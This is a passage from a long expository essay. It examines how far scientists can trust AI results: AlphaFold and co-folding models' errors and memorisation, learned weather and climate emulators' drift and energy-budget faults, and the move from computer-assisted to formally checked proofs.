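Part of the error is a slight warping of the whole molecule. AlphaFold's distances were typically accurate to within 0.1 Å for nearby residues, but off by 0.7 Å for those about 50 Å apart. When Terwilliger and colleagues used a program to bend each prediction smoothly towards the published structure, the median difference per protein fell from 1.0 to 0.4 Å. Pairs of crystal structures also differed by 0.4 Å after the same treatment. pLDDT is a poor guide to warping because it covers only a residue's immediate surroundings.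 PAE might reveal some of it, but Terwilliger and colleagues sorted the errors by pLDDT alone.

Side chains matter most to drug designers because they form much of the surface that a drug touches. Among residues with confidence scores above 70, 20 per cent of AlphaFold's side chains were in a clearly different position from the published one, and 7 per cent were incompatible with the X-ray data. For pairs of crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6 and 2 per cent. AlphaFold did no better on the residues that biologists care about. Of the 733 residues discussed by name in articles describing these proteins, 53 (7 per cent) had predicted side chains that were incompatible with the data.

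### Proteins with more than one shape

A prediction can match one measured structure perfectly and still mislead if the protein also has another shape. *Fold-switching* proteins are an extreme case, because part of the chain can rearrange completely, for example from helices into flat sheets. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaFold on 92 of these proteins. Laboratories had measured both shapes of each protein, and most of these structures were probably in AlphaFold's training data.

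Chakravarty and colleagues generated more than 280,000 predictions with several versions of AlphaFold, including two methods that alter the sequence alignment to encourage variety, but obtained both shapes for only 32 of the 92 proteins. They generated about 280,000 more for seven proteins with at least one shape that was not in the training data, and found that shape for only one of them. Seven is a small sample, and five of the seven belong to a single family. Chakravarty and colleagues also mention a newer method that has since predicted the missing shape of one of the other six.

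The predictions with the highest confidence were wrong more often. With the more successful of the two alignment methods, about 30 per cent of all predictions matched neither of the protein's known shapes, but among those AlphaFold ranked highest, the share was nearly 70 per cent. A biologist who followed the usual advice and kept the most confident predictions would have thrown away many correct structures and kept incorrect ones. Fold switchers are unusual proteins, so this doesn't overturn the evidence that pLDDT works well on ordinary ones, but a user can't tell from the output whether a protein is a fold switcher.

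AlphaFold 3 has a similar problem with cereblon, the human protein that the drug thalidomide binds to. Cereblon is open when it is empty, and laboratories have found it closed only when it holds a drug or similar molecule. Abramson and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form whether or not the user includes such a molecule. All ten predictions they show of the empty protein are closed. More generally, they warn that running the program repeatedly from different random starting points does not reproduce the range of shapes that a molecule takes in solution.

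### Physics or recall?

A program that had learned the forces between atoms should be able to work out that cereblon opens when its drug is removed, whereas one that matches new sequences to structures it has seen before might well give the familiar structure every time. Chakravarty and colleagues looked for signs of such recall in RfaH, a bacterial protein. One end of RfaH forms a bundle of helices when the protein is inactive and a sheet when it is active. This end folds into the sheet when biologists produce it on its own.

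Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold the sequence of this end without any related sequences, and did not let the network feed its output back in. With only one sequence, the network had no evidence about which positions change together, so the answer had to come from what was stored in its weights during training. All 25 predictions showed the helices. The isolated piece actually forms a sheet, but the helices occur in the whole inactive protein, whose structure was probably in the training data. A physical calculation should have given the sheet, so memory is the more likely explanation.

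Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three other *co-folding* programs, which predict the structure of a protein and its ligand together. A *ligand* is a molecule that binds to a protein, as most drugs do. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 places about 81 per cent of ligands within 2 Å of their measured position. Masters and colleagues checked whether it would still put a ligand in its usual place after they had ruined its binding site.

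Masters and colleagues started with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Eleven of CDK2's residues have side chains that touch the ATP. They changed all eleven to glycine, which has almost no side chain, so little was left to hold the ATP in place. In a second version, they used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket, and in a third, they replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity. With glycine, all four programs left the ATP where it had been. With phenylalanine, two kept it entirely inside the pocket, and the others moved it only partly. In some predictions, atoms overlapped, which is physically impossible.

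To check their expectations, Masters and colleagues simulated the atoms' motion using known physical forces. In the simulations, ATP was in its site 61 per cent of the time with normal CDK2, 42 per cent with the glycine version and never with the other two. The programs' answers for the glycine version may therefore be reasonable, because ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone, but their answers for the crowded and mismatched pockets are much harder to defend.

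AlphaFold 3 did much the same in a larger test. Masters and colleagues altered the binding sites in 285 protein-ligand complexes. In more than half of the complexes that AlphaFold 3 originally predicted correctly, it left the ligand in place whichever alteration they made. The program was not noticeably less likely to leave the ligand in a disrupted site when its confidence was high.

These errors need not come from memorizing a particular complex, since three of the four programs also left a drug-like molecule in the ruined pocket of MEK1, a complex that was in none of their training sets. Masters and colleagues point out that changing a few residues hardly affects the search for related sequences. The program therefore gets nearly the same alignment and predicts nearly the same structure. This is a serious weakness for anyone studying mutations, since a single changed residue can cause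 a disease or make a drug stop working. AlphaFold 2's developers warned, as Agarwal and McShan note, that they had not trained or tested it to predict the effects of mutations.

But the programs do respond to some mutations. Among the complexes that AlphaFold 3 was most confident about, it placed 78 per cent of ligands correctly in the normal site. After the mutations, only 42 to 52 per cent were still in that position. In the mismatched version of CDK2, two of the other programs laid a flat ring of the ATP against a tryptophan introduced by the mutations, which is chemically sensible.

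AlphaFold 3's predictions also shifted in the right direction, though too gradually, when Masters and colleagues changed a ligand instead of the protein. They added methyl groups (a carbon with three hydrogens) to glucose one at a time, which made it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds. The predicted position of the glucose hardly changed after the first addition and moved gradually out of the pocket as they added more. In the physical simulation, glucose stayed in the pocket 81 per cent of the time with one methyl group, but only 6 per cent with two.

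Chakravarty and colleagues also cite earlier research that used part of AlphaFold 2 to score varied models of 283 proteins. It reliably picked out the models that agreed with experiment, which suggests that the network has learned something about what makes a structure stable. But when Chakravarty and colleagues used the same method to pick the more stable of a fold switcher's two shapes, it was right half the time, no better than chance. AlphaFold seems able to tell a good structure from a bad one, but not to judge which of two good structures is more stable.

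### Newer programs

*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) found a similar mixture in Boltz-2, a newer program of the same type as AlphaFold 3. On a handful of molecules, Boltz-2 produced physically reasonable changes of shape, but it leaned too far towards the crystal-like structures in its training data. Running such a program many times shows which shapes it produces most often, but a shape that appears once in a million runs would take about a million runs to find. Hasyim's method instead keeps the early part of a run, changes the random noise in the rest, and accepts or rejects the new structure by a rule that favours rarely seen shapes. A later correction removes the effect of the rule, giving an estimate of how often Boltz-2 itself would produce each shape.

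Pearl, another recent program, makes the same kind of mistake. Its developers' paper, *Pearl* (2025), shows that Pearl and Boltz-2 both put an inhibitor of the coronavirus's main protease in the wrong pocket, because they tend to place molecules in pockets that are common in the training data.

Familiarity also affects predictions of how tightly a drug will bind. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested the program Nesso-1 and found that it did better on familiar protein families. It did not do significantly better on drugs that resembled those in its training data. A developer who tests such a program on new drugs but familiar proteins will therefore overestimate how well it works on a new protein.

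A program's confidence score can mislead, so users might instead run the program many times and check whether its predictions agree. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) examined more than 13,000 sets of 25 predictions each and concluded that agreement is a sign of accuracy. But agreement can't reveal an error that the program makes every time. For example, AlphaFold 3's ten predictions of empty cereblon agreed with one another even though they were all wrong.

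### When a prediction is enough

The accuracy a biologist needs depends on the question. Someone tracing how proteins evolved may want to know whether two distant relatives have the same overall fold. Terwilliger and colleagues point out that such relatives often differ by 2 or 3 Å, so a typical error of about 1 Å hardly matters. A prediction with high pLDDT and low PAE is usually good enough for this and for planning experiments, such as deciding which flexible ends to cut off a protein so that it will crystallize.

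Predictions are also safe to use where a later step would expose a mistake, as when crystallographers use one as a starting model for interpreting X-ray data. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where this worked after every starting model taken from known structures had failed. Drug researchers can use a prediction to choose promising molecules from a large collection, because they will test them in the laboratory. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* cites trials in which researchers found about as many new ligands, of similar quality, with AlphaFold 2's predictions as with measured structures.

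A biologist still needs an experiment when the conclusion rests on details that AlphaFold often gets wrong without warning, such as the position of a particular side chain, the effect of a mutation, or the shape a protein takes when it binds something left out of the prediction. Physical simulations can catch some errors more cheaply than experiments, and Masters and colleagues recommend them, along with simple checks for overlapping atoms. But a chemist who wants to extend a drug to reach one more side chain should first measure the structure with the drug in place. Researchers usually count a predicted position as correct if it is within 2 Å of the measured one, but *Pearl*'s developers found that many predictions that pass this test miss contacts essential to how the drug binds.

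## Can AI models be trusted on the weather, and on the climate?

Anyone can check a weather forecast by waiting, whereas checking one of AlphaFold's protein structures takes a laboratory. AI models trained on past weather now have a better record than the best physical models on most measures. Climate scientists would like to use similar models to project the climate of a warmer world, but nobody can check a projection for 2100 in time to use it, and a good record on tomorrow's weather is only weak evidence that such a projection is right.

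### How a physical model forecasts the weather

A physical model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each. The laws of motion, heat and conservation of mass determine how fast these quantities change. The program calculates the rates of change, uses them to update every box to a few minutes later, and repeats. Suppose a wind of 10 metres per second blows from a direction in which the air gets 1 °C warmer every 100 kilometres. In ten minutes the wind carries the air 6 kilometres, so the temperature in the box rises by 0.06 °C. A ten-day forecast takes 1,440 of these ten-minute steps for every box.

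The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a leading physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), with boxes about 9 kilometres wide. Many clouds are smaller than that, so the model can't simulate them individually. Instead it uses *parameterisations*, formulas that estimate the combined effect of clouds, turbulence and other small processes from the average conditions in a box. Modellers can't measure some of the numbers in these formulas directly or derive them from theory, so they adjust those numbers until the model behaves realistically, which is called *tuning*.

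A forecast also needs a starting point, called an *analysis*, which is a best estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Forecasters make it by combining recent observations with a short forecast from the physical model, which fills the gaps between weather stations, balloons and satellites. ECMWF has applied the same procedure to old observations to produce ERA5, a *reanalysis* of the world's weather since 1940. Most learned models train on ERA5.

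### How a learned model forecasts the weather

Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart, say at 06:00 and 12:00, and predicts the state at 18:00. It stores each state on a grid of about a million points. One part of the network transfers this information to a coarser mesh that covers the globe and links distant points as well as near ones. The network passes numbers along these links, and a final part converts the result back into temperatures, winds and pressures on the grid. GraphCast then treats its prediction as the latest state and predicts the next one, six hours later. A ten-day forecast takes 40 of these steps.

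*Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues, 2024) describes how GraphCast's developers trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. They had it forecast up to 12 steps ahead so that it learned to limit the growth of its own errors. ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) works similarly. Once trained, such models need 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing than physics-based models and produce a ten-day forecast in under two minutes.

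Learned models still depend on physical ones. They are trained on a reanalysis that a physical model helped to produce, and *AIFS* (2024), the paper that introduced ECMWF's system, notes that their live forecasts start from a physical model's analysis. Ordinary training also doesn't rule out impossible weather, such as negative rainfall. ECMWF's developers therefore limited the network's output, which improved its rainfall forecasts considerably, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025).

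The usual training method also has the side effect of favouring cautious forecasts, because it adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town with winds of 40 metres per second or to miss it and leave the air still. A forecast of 40 is right half the time and wrong by 40 the other half, for an average squared error of 800. A forecast of 20 is always wrong by 20, for an average of 400. Training therefore favours the forecast of 20, even though the wind won't be 20 in either case.

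GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, avoids this averaging. Like AlphaFold 3, it uses diffusion, turning random noise into one plausible next state of the atmosphere. Different noise gives a different outcome, so forecasters can run it many times and count how often the storm hits. Such a set of forecasts is called an *ensemble*. ECMWF's learned ensemble has 51 members, so if the storm hits in 17 of them, the forecast is a one-in-three chance. Forecasters can later check how well calibrated such forecasts are.

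### The record so far

ECMWF put the single-forecast version of AIFS into regular service in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) announced the ensemble version that July, to run alongside the physical model, the IFS. Second versions of both AIFS systems went live on 12 May 2026. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS has errors 5 to 15 per cent lower than the IFS for most variables, in forecasts up to 15 days ahead. For rain, this gives up to an extra day's notice. AIFS is also much better at predicting where a tropical cyclone will go, but it tends to underestimate how strong the storm will be. Its grid spacing is 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the IFS, so the physical model is still needed for local detail.

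The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) also runs learned models alongside its physical ones. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that a 16-day forecast from one of them takes about 40 minutes and 0.3 per cent of the computing that the agency's physical model needs.

Hurricane forecasting has been the most public test of learned weather models. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) cites a preliminary comparison over 13 Atlantic storms. The average error in storm position five days ahead was 165 nautical miles for DeepMind's model and 360 for NOAA's physical model. The comparison left out ECMWF's physical model, which usually predicts storm tracks much better than NOAA's. But DeepMind's model also beat the official forecasts, which human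 specialists produce by weighing many models.

The National Hurricane Center now blends DeepMind's model into some of its own forecasting aids. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) quotes Dan Brown, the center's head of operations, as saying that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, so specialists still decide which to rely on. The UK's Met Office is testing Google's newest model, WeatherNext 3, but in *Exploring future forecasting* it describes AI as a complement to physical models and still bases its severe weather warnings on physics. dpa-AFX's *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts* (2026) reports Google's claim that the model beats the leading physical and machine-learning systems, but that claim rests on the company's own tests.

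Learned models are less reliable on weather more extreme than anything in their training data. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues retrained Nvidia's FourCastNet model after removing all tropical cyclones of category 3 or above from its data. Its ordinary forecasts were about as good as before, but it could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast category 5 storms properly. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model retained some skill there because it carried over what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) cites two other studies in which learned models did worse than physical ones on record-breaking events.

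A learned weather model can become less accurate when the method of estimating the atmosphere's current state changes. In 2026 ECMWF upgraded the IFS, which also changed the analyses, or estimates of the atmosphere, that AIFS starts from. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the first version of AIFS had errors up to 20 per cent larger in near-surface temperature when it started from the new analyses. Because ECMWF could compare the forecasts with real weather, it found the problem in testing and corrected nearly all of it with further training before the upgrade.

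Forecast scores did not reveal a different fault in the first version of AIFS. The model poorly represented the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Its vertical winds were much too strong at the top of the atmosphere. The second version gets the circulation right, but Clare and colleagues found that the correction did not directly improve the forecast scores. A model can therefore have a serious physical fault and still forecast the weather well.

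### Why a small error matters more for climate

Forecast scores would miss some faults, such as errors in the planet's energy budget. The Earth's temperature is steady when the planet loses as much energy to space as it absorbs from the Sun. Suppose a model's clouds reflect slightly too little sunlight, so the simulated planet absorbs 1 watt too much per square metre. Over five days, or 432,000 seconds, each square metre gains an extra 432,000 joules. Warming the column of air above it by 1 °C takes about 10 million joules, so even if all the extra energy stayed in the air, the forecast would be only about 0.04 °C too warm, which is too little for its users to notice.

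In a climate projection, the surplus keeps adding heat until the planet is warm enough to radiate it away. Nayak, Armour and Battisti, in *Evaluating Physical Climate Model Emulators for Global Warming Projections*, use a standard pair of equations for this:

*C* d*T*/d*t* = *F* + *λT* − *εγ*(*T* − *T*₀)

*C*₀ d*T*₀/d*t* = *γ*(*T* − *T*₀)

*T* is the warming of the surface and *T*₀ is that of the deep ocean. *C* and *C*₀ are their heat capacities. *F* is the extra energy coming in, in watts per square metre, and the terms with *γ* describe the flow of heat into the deep ocean, with *ε* as a correction factor. The *feedback parameter*, *λ*, is the change in the energy balance for each degree of warming. It is negative in a stable climate because a warmer planet loses more energy to space.

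When warming stops, the surface and the deep ocean have warmed equally, so the equations reduce to *F* + *λT* = 0, or *T* = −*F*/*λ*. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.71 watts per square metre. If that eventually warms the surface by 3 °C, the best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), then *λ* is −3.71/3, or about −1.24. An error of 1 watt per square metre therefore shifts the final temperature by 1/1.24, or about 0.8 °C, which is more than half the warming between pre-industrial times and 2023.

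Climate scientists can remove much of an error like this by subtracting a simulation of today's climate from one of the future, since a constant error affects both. An error in *λ* itself is more dangerous. If a model's *λ* is −0.9 instead of −1.24, doubling carbon dioxide warms its simulated climate by 4.1 °C instead of 3 °C. But *λ* multiplies the warming, so the error has no effect when there is no warming, and the model could still reproduce today's average climate perfectly.

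### Three climate emulators

The programs that scientists hope to use for climate differ in how much physics they keep. Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves the equations for the large-scale movement of air, in its *dynamical core*, and uses neural networks in place of all the parameterisations. ACE2, from the research institute Ai2, has no equations of motion. Its network of 450 million parameters predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state, the sea-surface temperature, the sea ice and the carbon dioxide concentration. The designers added a correction that makes it conserve air and water.

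Nvidia's cBottle, short for "Climate in a Bottle", takes the average sea-surface temperatures for a month and generates a plausible atmosphere for a particular hour from random noise, instead of stepping forward from the hour before. All three models learned from ERA5 and need sea temperatures as an input. They can estimate how the atmosphere would behave above a warmer ocean, but another model has to supply the warmer ocean temperatures.

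Climate emulators are attractive mainly because they are fast. A physical climate model takes so much computing time that scientists can run only a few simulations of each possible future. With an emulator they could run thousands, enough to estimate how often a rare flood or heatwave would occur.

### A sea two degrees warmer

Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature*, gave the three emulators a test that is standard for physical models. They ran each emulator for ten simulated years with normal sea temperatures, and again with the sea 2 °C warmer everywhere. They then compared the changes with those in AM4, a physical model from a NOAA laboratory.

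| Response to the warmer sea | AM4 (physical) | NeuralGCM (hybrid) | ACE2 (learned) | cBottle (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land warms more than the sea | Yes | Yes | No; some land cools | No |
| Extra warming high above the tropics | Yes | Yes | Much weaker | Much weaker |
| Average rainfall increases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increase in the heaviest tropical rain, per °C | 4.6% | 3.8% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
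| Planet loses more energy overall | Yes | No data | Yes, but less | No, it gains energy |

The emulators did surprisingly well on rain. Warm air can hold more water vapour, and moister air produces heavier rain. Both relationships appear in today's weather, such as in the contrast between the tropics and cooler regions, so a network can learn them from ERA5 and apply them to a warmer world. However, Zhang and Merlis found signs that some errors had cancelled out. In a warmer climate, heavy rain should start only at a higher humidity. The emulators raised this threshold too little, which produced too much rain, but they also underestimated how much rain would increase in the moistest air, which lowered the total.

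The two fully learned models got land warming wrong. Physicists understand well why land should warm faster than the sea. Winds even out the temperature several kilometres up, and condensing water vapour makes the air there warm more than the sea surface below. Less water condenses over dry land, so the ground warms about as much as the air above it. NeuralGCM reproduced both this pattern and the extra warming high above the tropics. Zhang and Merlis suggest that it did so because its dynamical core keeps winds and temperatures consistent with each other.

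The energy budget of cBottle is a more serious problem. When the sea warmed, the extra sunlight absorbed by the simulated planet exceeded the extra heat it lost, so its *λ* was positive. If the sea's temperature could respond, it would keep rising without limit. When Zhang and Merlis warmed only patches of the ocean, cBottle's response was stable. Patches of warm water resemble El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that occurs several times in the training data, whereas that data has no example of the whole ocean warming by 2 °C.

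NeuralGCM did best overall, but it does not report the energy leaving the top of the atmosphere, so Zhang and Merlis could not check its *λ*, the quantity that matters most for long-term warming. It was also sometimes unstable. It failed when they added the 2 °C to the sea temperatures used for ACE2, and it drifted until it broke down on Nvidia's processors, so they ran it on Google's. All three emulators misrepresented the Hadley circulation or its response to warming. The comparison is with only one physical model, AM4, so where the physics is uncertain, as with clouds, a difference from AM4 isn't necessarily a mistake.

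### Forecasts from an earlier climate

The real climate has already warmed enough to test learned models on it. Landsberg and Barnes examined land temperature forecasts from two weather models, FourCastNet and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, for the five northern winters from 2020 to 2025, all after the models' training data ended. Nine days ahead, FourCastNet's forecasts were 0.45 °C too cold on average and Pangu-Weather's were 0.07 °C too cold. The forecasts most closely resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier, and an even earlier climate in the eastern United States. Assuming that each day would be like the day nine days before gave the right average climate, although it is a poor way to forecast the weather.

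FourCastNet's forecasts were worst in the top tenth of temperatures, where they were 0.91 °C too cold. In the bottom tenth they had almost no error. The model's training data contained two to three times as many examples of today's cold weather as of today's hot weather. Part of the error may instead come from a mismatch between datasets, since the forecasts started from an American analysis and Landsberg and Barnes scored them against ERA5, but that would not obviously affect hot days more than cold ones.

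ACE2 shows that giving a model the cause of the warming isn't enough to prevent a cold bias. It was trained on the years 1940 to 2022, except for 1996 to 2010, so its training data included warmer years than those in the test. It also received the carbon dioxide concentration as an input. Its temperatures over land in winter were still 0.35 °C too low, and the error was largest where the climate had changed most. Landsberg and Barnes conclude that all three models lean towards the average of their training years.

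To test AI models in a warmer climate than today's, Rackow and colleagues had to use a simulation. They made ten-day forecasts with AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from each day of three years: 1955, a cold year in ERA5; 2023; and 2049 in a detailed physical simulation, when the world was 2.9 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. The models' typical errors were about the same in 2049 as in 2023. This is a success, and Rackow and colleagues take it as a sign that the processes behind day-to-day weather will not change fundamentally as the world warms.

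But in forecasts for 2049, two of the models gradually drifted colder, AIFS by 0.04 °C a day and Pangu-Weather by 0.07 °C. Over ten days, AIFS lost more than a quarter of the 1.5 °C of warming between 2023 and 2049, and Pangu-Weather lost nearly half, though Pangu-Weather also cools by 0.03 °C a day in today's climate. GraphCast kept the right global average only because it became too cold over land and too warm over tropical oceans, and these errors cancelled out. In forecasts for 1955, AIFS and GraphCast instead warmed by 0.3 °C, towards the climate they were trained on. This drift does little harm over ten days, but a climate simulation repeats the six-hour step tens of thousands of times, so the drift could build up.

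Some of the error arises because these weather models have no information about sea ice. In the simulation, much of the sea ice in the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, has melted by 2049, but the models forecast temperatures as if it were still there. Their success also needs a qualification, because the developers of AIFS and GraphCast trained them partly on data from the IFS, and a version of the IFS produced the simulation of 2049.

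In *Architectural Sensitivity of AI Weather Prediction Models*, Amiramjadi, Roth and Nowack (2026) used the same three years as the earlier study and added GenCast and NeuralGCM to the comparison. They found AIFS and NeuralGCM the most stable. GraphCast drifted cold. GenCast became too warm over the southern oceans and had lost nearly all its skill by the tenth day of its forecasts for 2049. AIFS did better than in the earlier study and GraphCast did worse, so ranking particular models on either result would be rash.

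### Winter and summer as a substitute for the future

A test against a simulated future is only as reliable as the simulation. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the seasons instead. A model trained only on winters has to extrapolate when tested on summers, and the laws of physics are the same in both. There is a precedent in climate science, where researchers already use *emergent constraints*. These are observable features of today's climate, such as the size of the seasonal temperature cycle, that correlate with how much future warming a model projects. If a model gets the feature wrong, researchers trust its projection less.

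Stanley-Clamp and colleagues first checked whether a change of season can stand in for a change of climate when testing models. They trained up to 200 small neural network designs to predict monthly rainfall. One version of each was trained on the cooler season and tested on the warmer one, and another was trained on 1979 to 1988 and tested on 2019 to 2025. In three of four regions, the designs that performed better under the change of season also performed better under the change of climate.

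They then tested seven network designs intended to replace parameterisations in a physical model. They trained each design three times for each combination of four regions and four seasons, giving 336 networks. Summer may be harder to predict than winter, so they divided each network's error by that of a network trained on the season being tested. For example, if a winter-trained network has an error of 6 in summer and a summer-trained one has an error of 4, the ratio is 1.5. The ratio generally rose as the training and test seasons became less alike, in every region and for every design.

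On one task, predicting sunlight and heat radiation at the ground, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also tried a simple physical formula with 38 adjustable numbers. Its error grew least from season to season, but it was the least accurate on the season it was fitted to. A set of small networks, with separate ones for clear and cloudy skies, ranked in the middle on both measures. Some physical structure therefore seems to help a network extrapolate, while making it somewhat less accurate on the season it was trained on.

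Relative errors can make a poor model look better than it is, though, because a model that is bad everywhere has less room to get worse. This limits what we can learn from *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, by Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026). They trained three emulators only on simulations of 1850 to 2014 and tested them on later years and on futures with low and very high emissions. ClimaX, the most accurate of the three, had rainfall errors up to 8.44 per cent larger under the new conditions, while its temperature predictions worsened less. But they acknowledge that even on familiar data, their emulators' errors were about three to five times those of the best emulators.

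Even so, their reason for leaving out simulated futures is sound. Developers often train emulators on a physical model's simulations of the coming century. An emulator tested on another such simulation may then do well without being able to extrapolate, because it has already learned from similar futures.

### Why scientists trust physical climate models

Nobody can check a physical model's projection for 2100 either. Scientists trust these models partly because they are built on conservation of energy and the laws of motion. These laws will hold in 2100 as they do today, and physicists have tested them far outside the range of the Earth's climate. That gives scientists reason to expect a physical model to work in a warmer world, even without data from one.

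Scientists also test models with *hindcasts*, simulations of the past. They start a model in the nineteenth century, supply the known changes in greenhouse gases, volcanic dust and sunlight, and check whether it reproduces the warming observed since. Predictions made in advance are stronger evidence, and the projections that climate scientists published from the 1970s onwards have mostly matched later warming, after correcting for differences between assumed and actual emissions.

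Nayak and colleagues show that a successful hindcast is weaker evidence than it looks. They treated each of four physical climate models as if it were the real Earth. For each model, they kept only the versions of the two-layer energy-balance equations that matched its warming and ocean heat up to 2020, then compared their projections for the end of the century with the model's own. The average projection was close for three of the models, but about 0.4 °C too low for the fourth. The versions that fitted the past also gave substantially different projections. Some of the good averages were partly luck, because an error in the feedback cancelled an error in how fast the ocean absorbed heat. These equations are far simpler than a full climate model, but the problem is general, because several different futures can follow from the same past.

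Scientists gain further confidence when models from different research groups agree, for example, that land will warm faster than the sea. But the groups share ideas and sometimes code, so their models may share mistakes. The philosopher Wendy Parker has argued that agreement among today's climate models does not by itself show that a projection is likely to be true. Judging by observations, the latest models overestimate warming on average, so the IPCC weighed their projections against other evidence.

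Physical models, like most simulations, are essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense too. Modellers commonly adjust how a model represents clouds until its energy budget balances, so a balanced budget is no evidence that the model represents clouds correctly. Clouds are also a main reason physical models disagree about future warming.

Given this mixture of strengths and faults, Parker argues that scientists should ask whether a climate model is *adequate for a purpose*, rather than whether it is true or even accurate in general. A map of the London Underground puts stations in the wrong places but still shows passengers where to change trains, though it may badly mislead someone who uses it to judge a walking distance. Likewise, a physical climate model may be adequate for estimating how much the world will warm on average, but not for predicting rainfall in a single valley.

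A test is evidence that a model is adequate for some purpose only if an inadequate model would probably have failed it. A ten-day forecast is a severe test of whether a model can predict next week's weather, but a weak test of whether it can predict the effect of doubled carbon dioxide, since a model with the wrong *λ* could easily pass.

### Which grounds carry over to learned models?

Part of the case for trusting NeuralGCM rests on known equations, which its core solves, but a neural network handles its clouds and radiation. ACE2 conserves air and water by design, but most of its physics is learned. cBottle has even less physics built in. In tests with a warmer sea, NeuralGCM also came closest to the physical model in its patterns of temperature and wind. ACE2 did no better than cBottle on these patterns. Both largely missed the extra warming high above the tropics, and ACE2 even predicted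 cooling over some of the land.

Hindcasts are weaker evidence for learned models than for physical ones. A learned model that reproduces the climate of the past 40 years is largely reproducing its training data. Modellers tune physical models to the past too, but those models have far fewer adjustable parameters than ACE2's 450 million. Developers can hold back some years for testing, as ACE2's did, but the climate in those years is much the same as in the rest. Agreement between learned models is also weaker evidence when they were all trained on ERA5. FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and ACE2, for example, all err in the same direction, by being too cold.

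AI models may already be adequate for some purposes. To estimate how bad a winter could be in the present climate, an insurer might use an emulator to generate thousands of winters, after checking that it reproduces the spread of real ones and does not underestimate the worst. Rackow and colleagues suggest using a physical model to simulate the changing climate and a learned model to fill in detail between its results. The physical model would then set the trend, and the learned model would run for only a few days at a time, which would limit its drift.

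Training on physical simulations of several climates can remove some of the faults. Zhang and Merlis note that a version of ACE2 trained this way does warm the land more than the sea. But such an emulator also learns any errors in how the physical model represents clouds and land. It can give an official planning a sea wall a thousand projections instead of ten, but if the physical model has the wrong *λ*, all thousand are likely to have it too.

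## Can a proof be accepted if nobody has read it?

A trained reader can check a mathematical proof straight away, unlike a climate projection for 2100, because each step must follow logically from what came before. For most of the history of mathematics, people accepted a proof after several such readers had checked it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, announced a proof of the four-colour theorem that no reader could check in this way.

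Appel and Haken supposed that some flat maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They showed that it must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a long list. A computer then spent about 1,200 hours going through the list and showing, for each arrangement, that a map containing it can be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps can. Every map smaller than the smallest exception can be coloured with four, so the exception can be too, which means that no exception exists.

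The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting Appel and Haken's proof meant changing the idea of a proof. Until then, he held, a proof had to be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician could go through all of it and see that it was right. Nobody could survey the computer's part, so believing the theorem meant believing that engineers had built the machine properly and that Appel and Haken had programmed it correctly. The evidence for this is empirical, like the evidence for a theory in physics. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius called Simon that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought relying on a computer has the same form, even if we have better grounds for trusting computers.

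Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. If so, a sufficiently reliable computer can do the surveying. But Appel and Haken had written their program for this one problem, and nobody had proved that it did what they intended.

Human referees later struggled with another computer-assisted proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts how twelve referees for the journal *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for four years and declared themselves 99 per cent sure. To settle the matter, Hales started a project in 2003 to turn the whole argument,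 including the computations, into a formal proof, which was completed in August 2014. Georges Gonthier had already finished a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, covering both the correctness of the program and the argument around it.

### How Lean checks a proof

The definition of a formal proof goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) describes a formal proof as a list of statements. Each statement *B* is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, *A* and "*A* implies *B*". Checking such a list takes no insight, but writing one takes so many steps that Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has ever submitted one to a journal.

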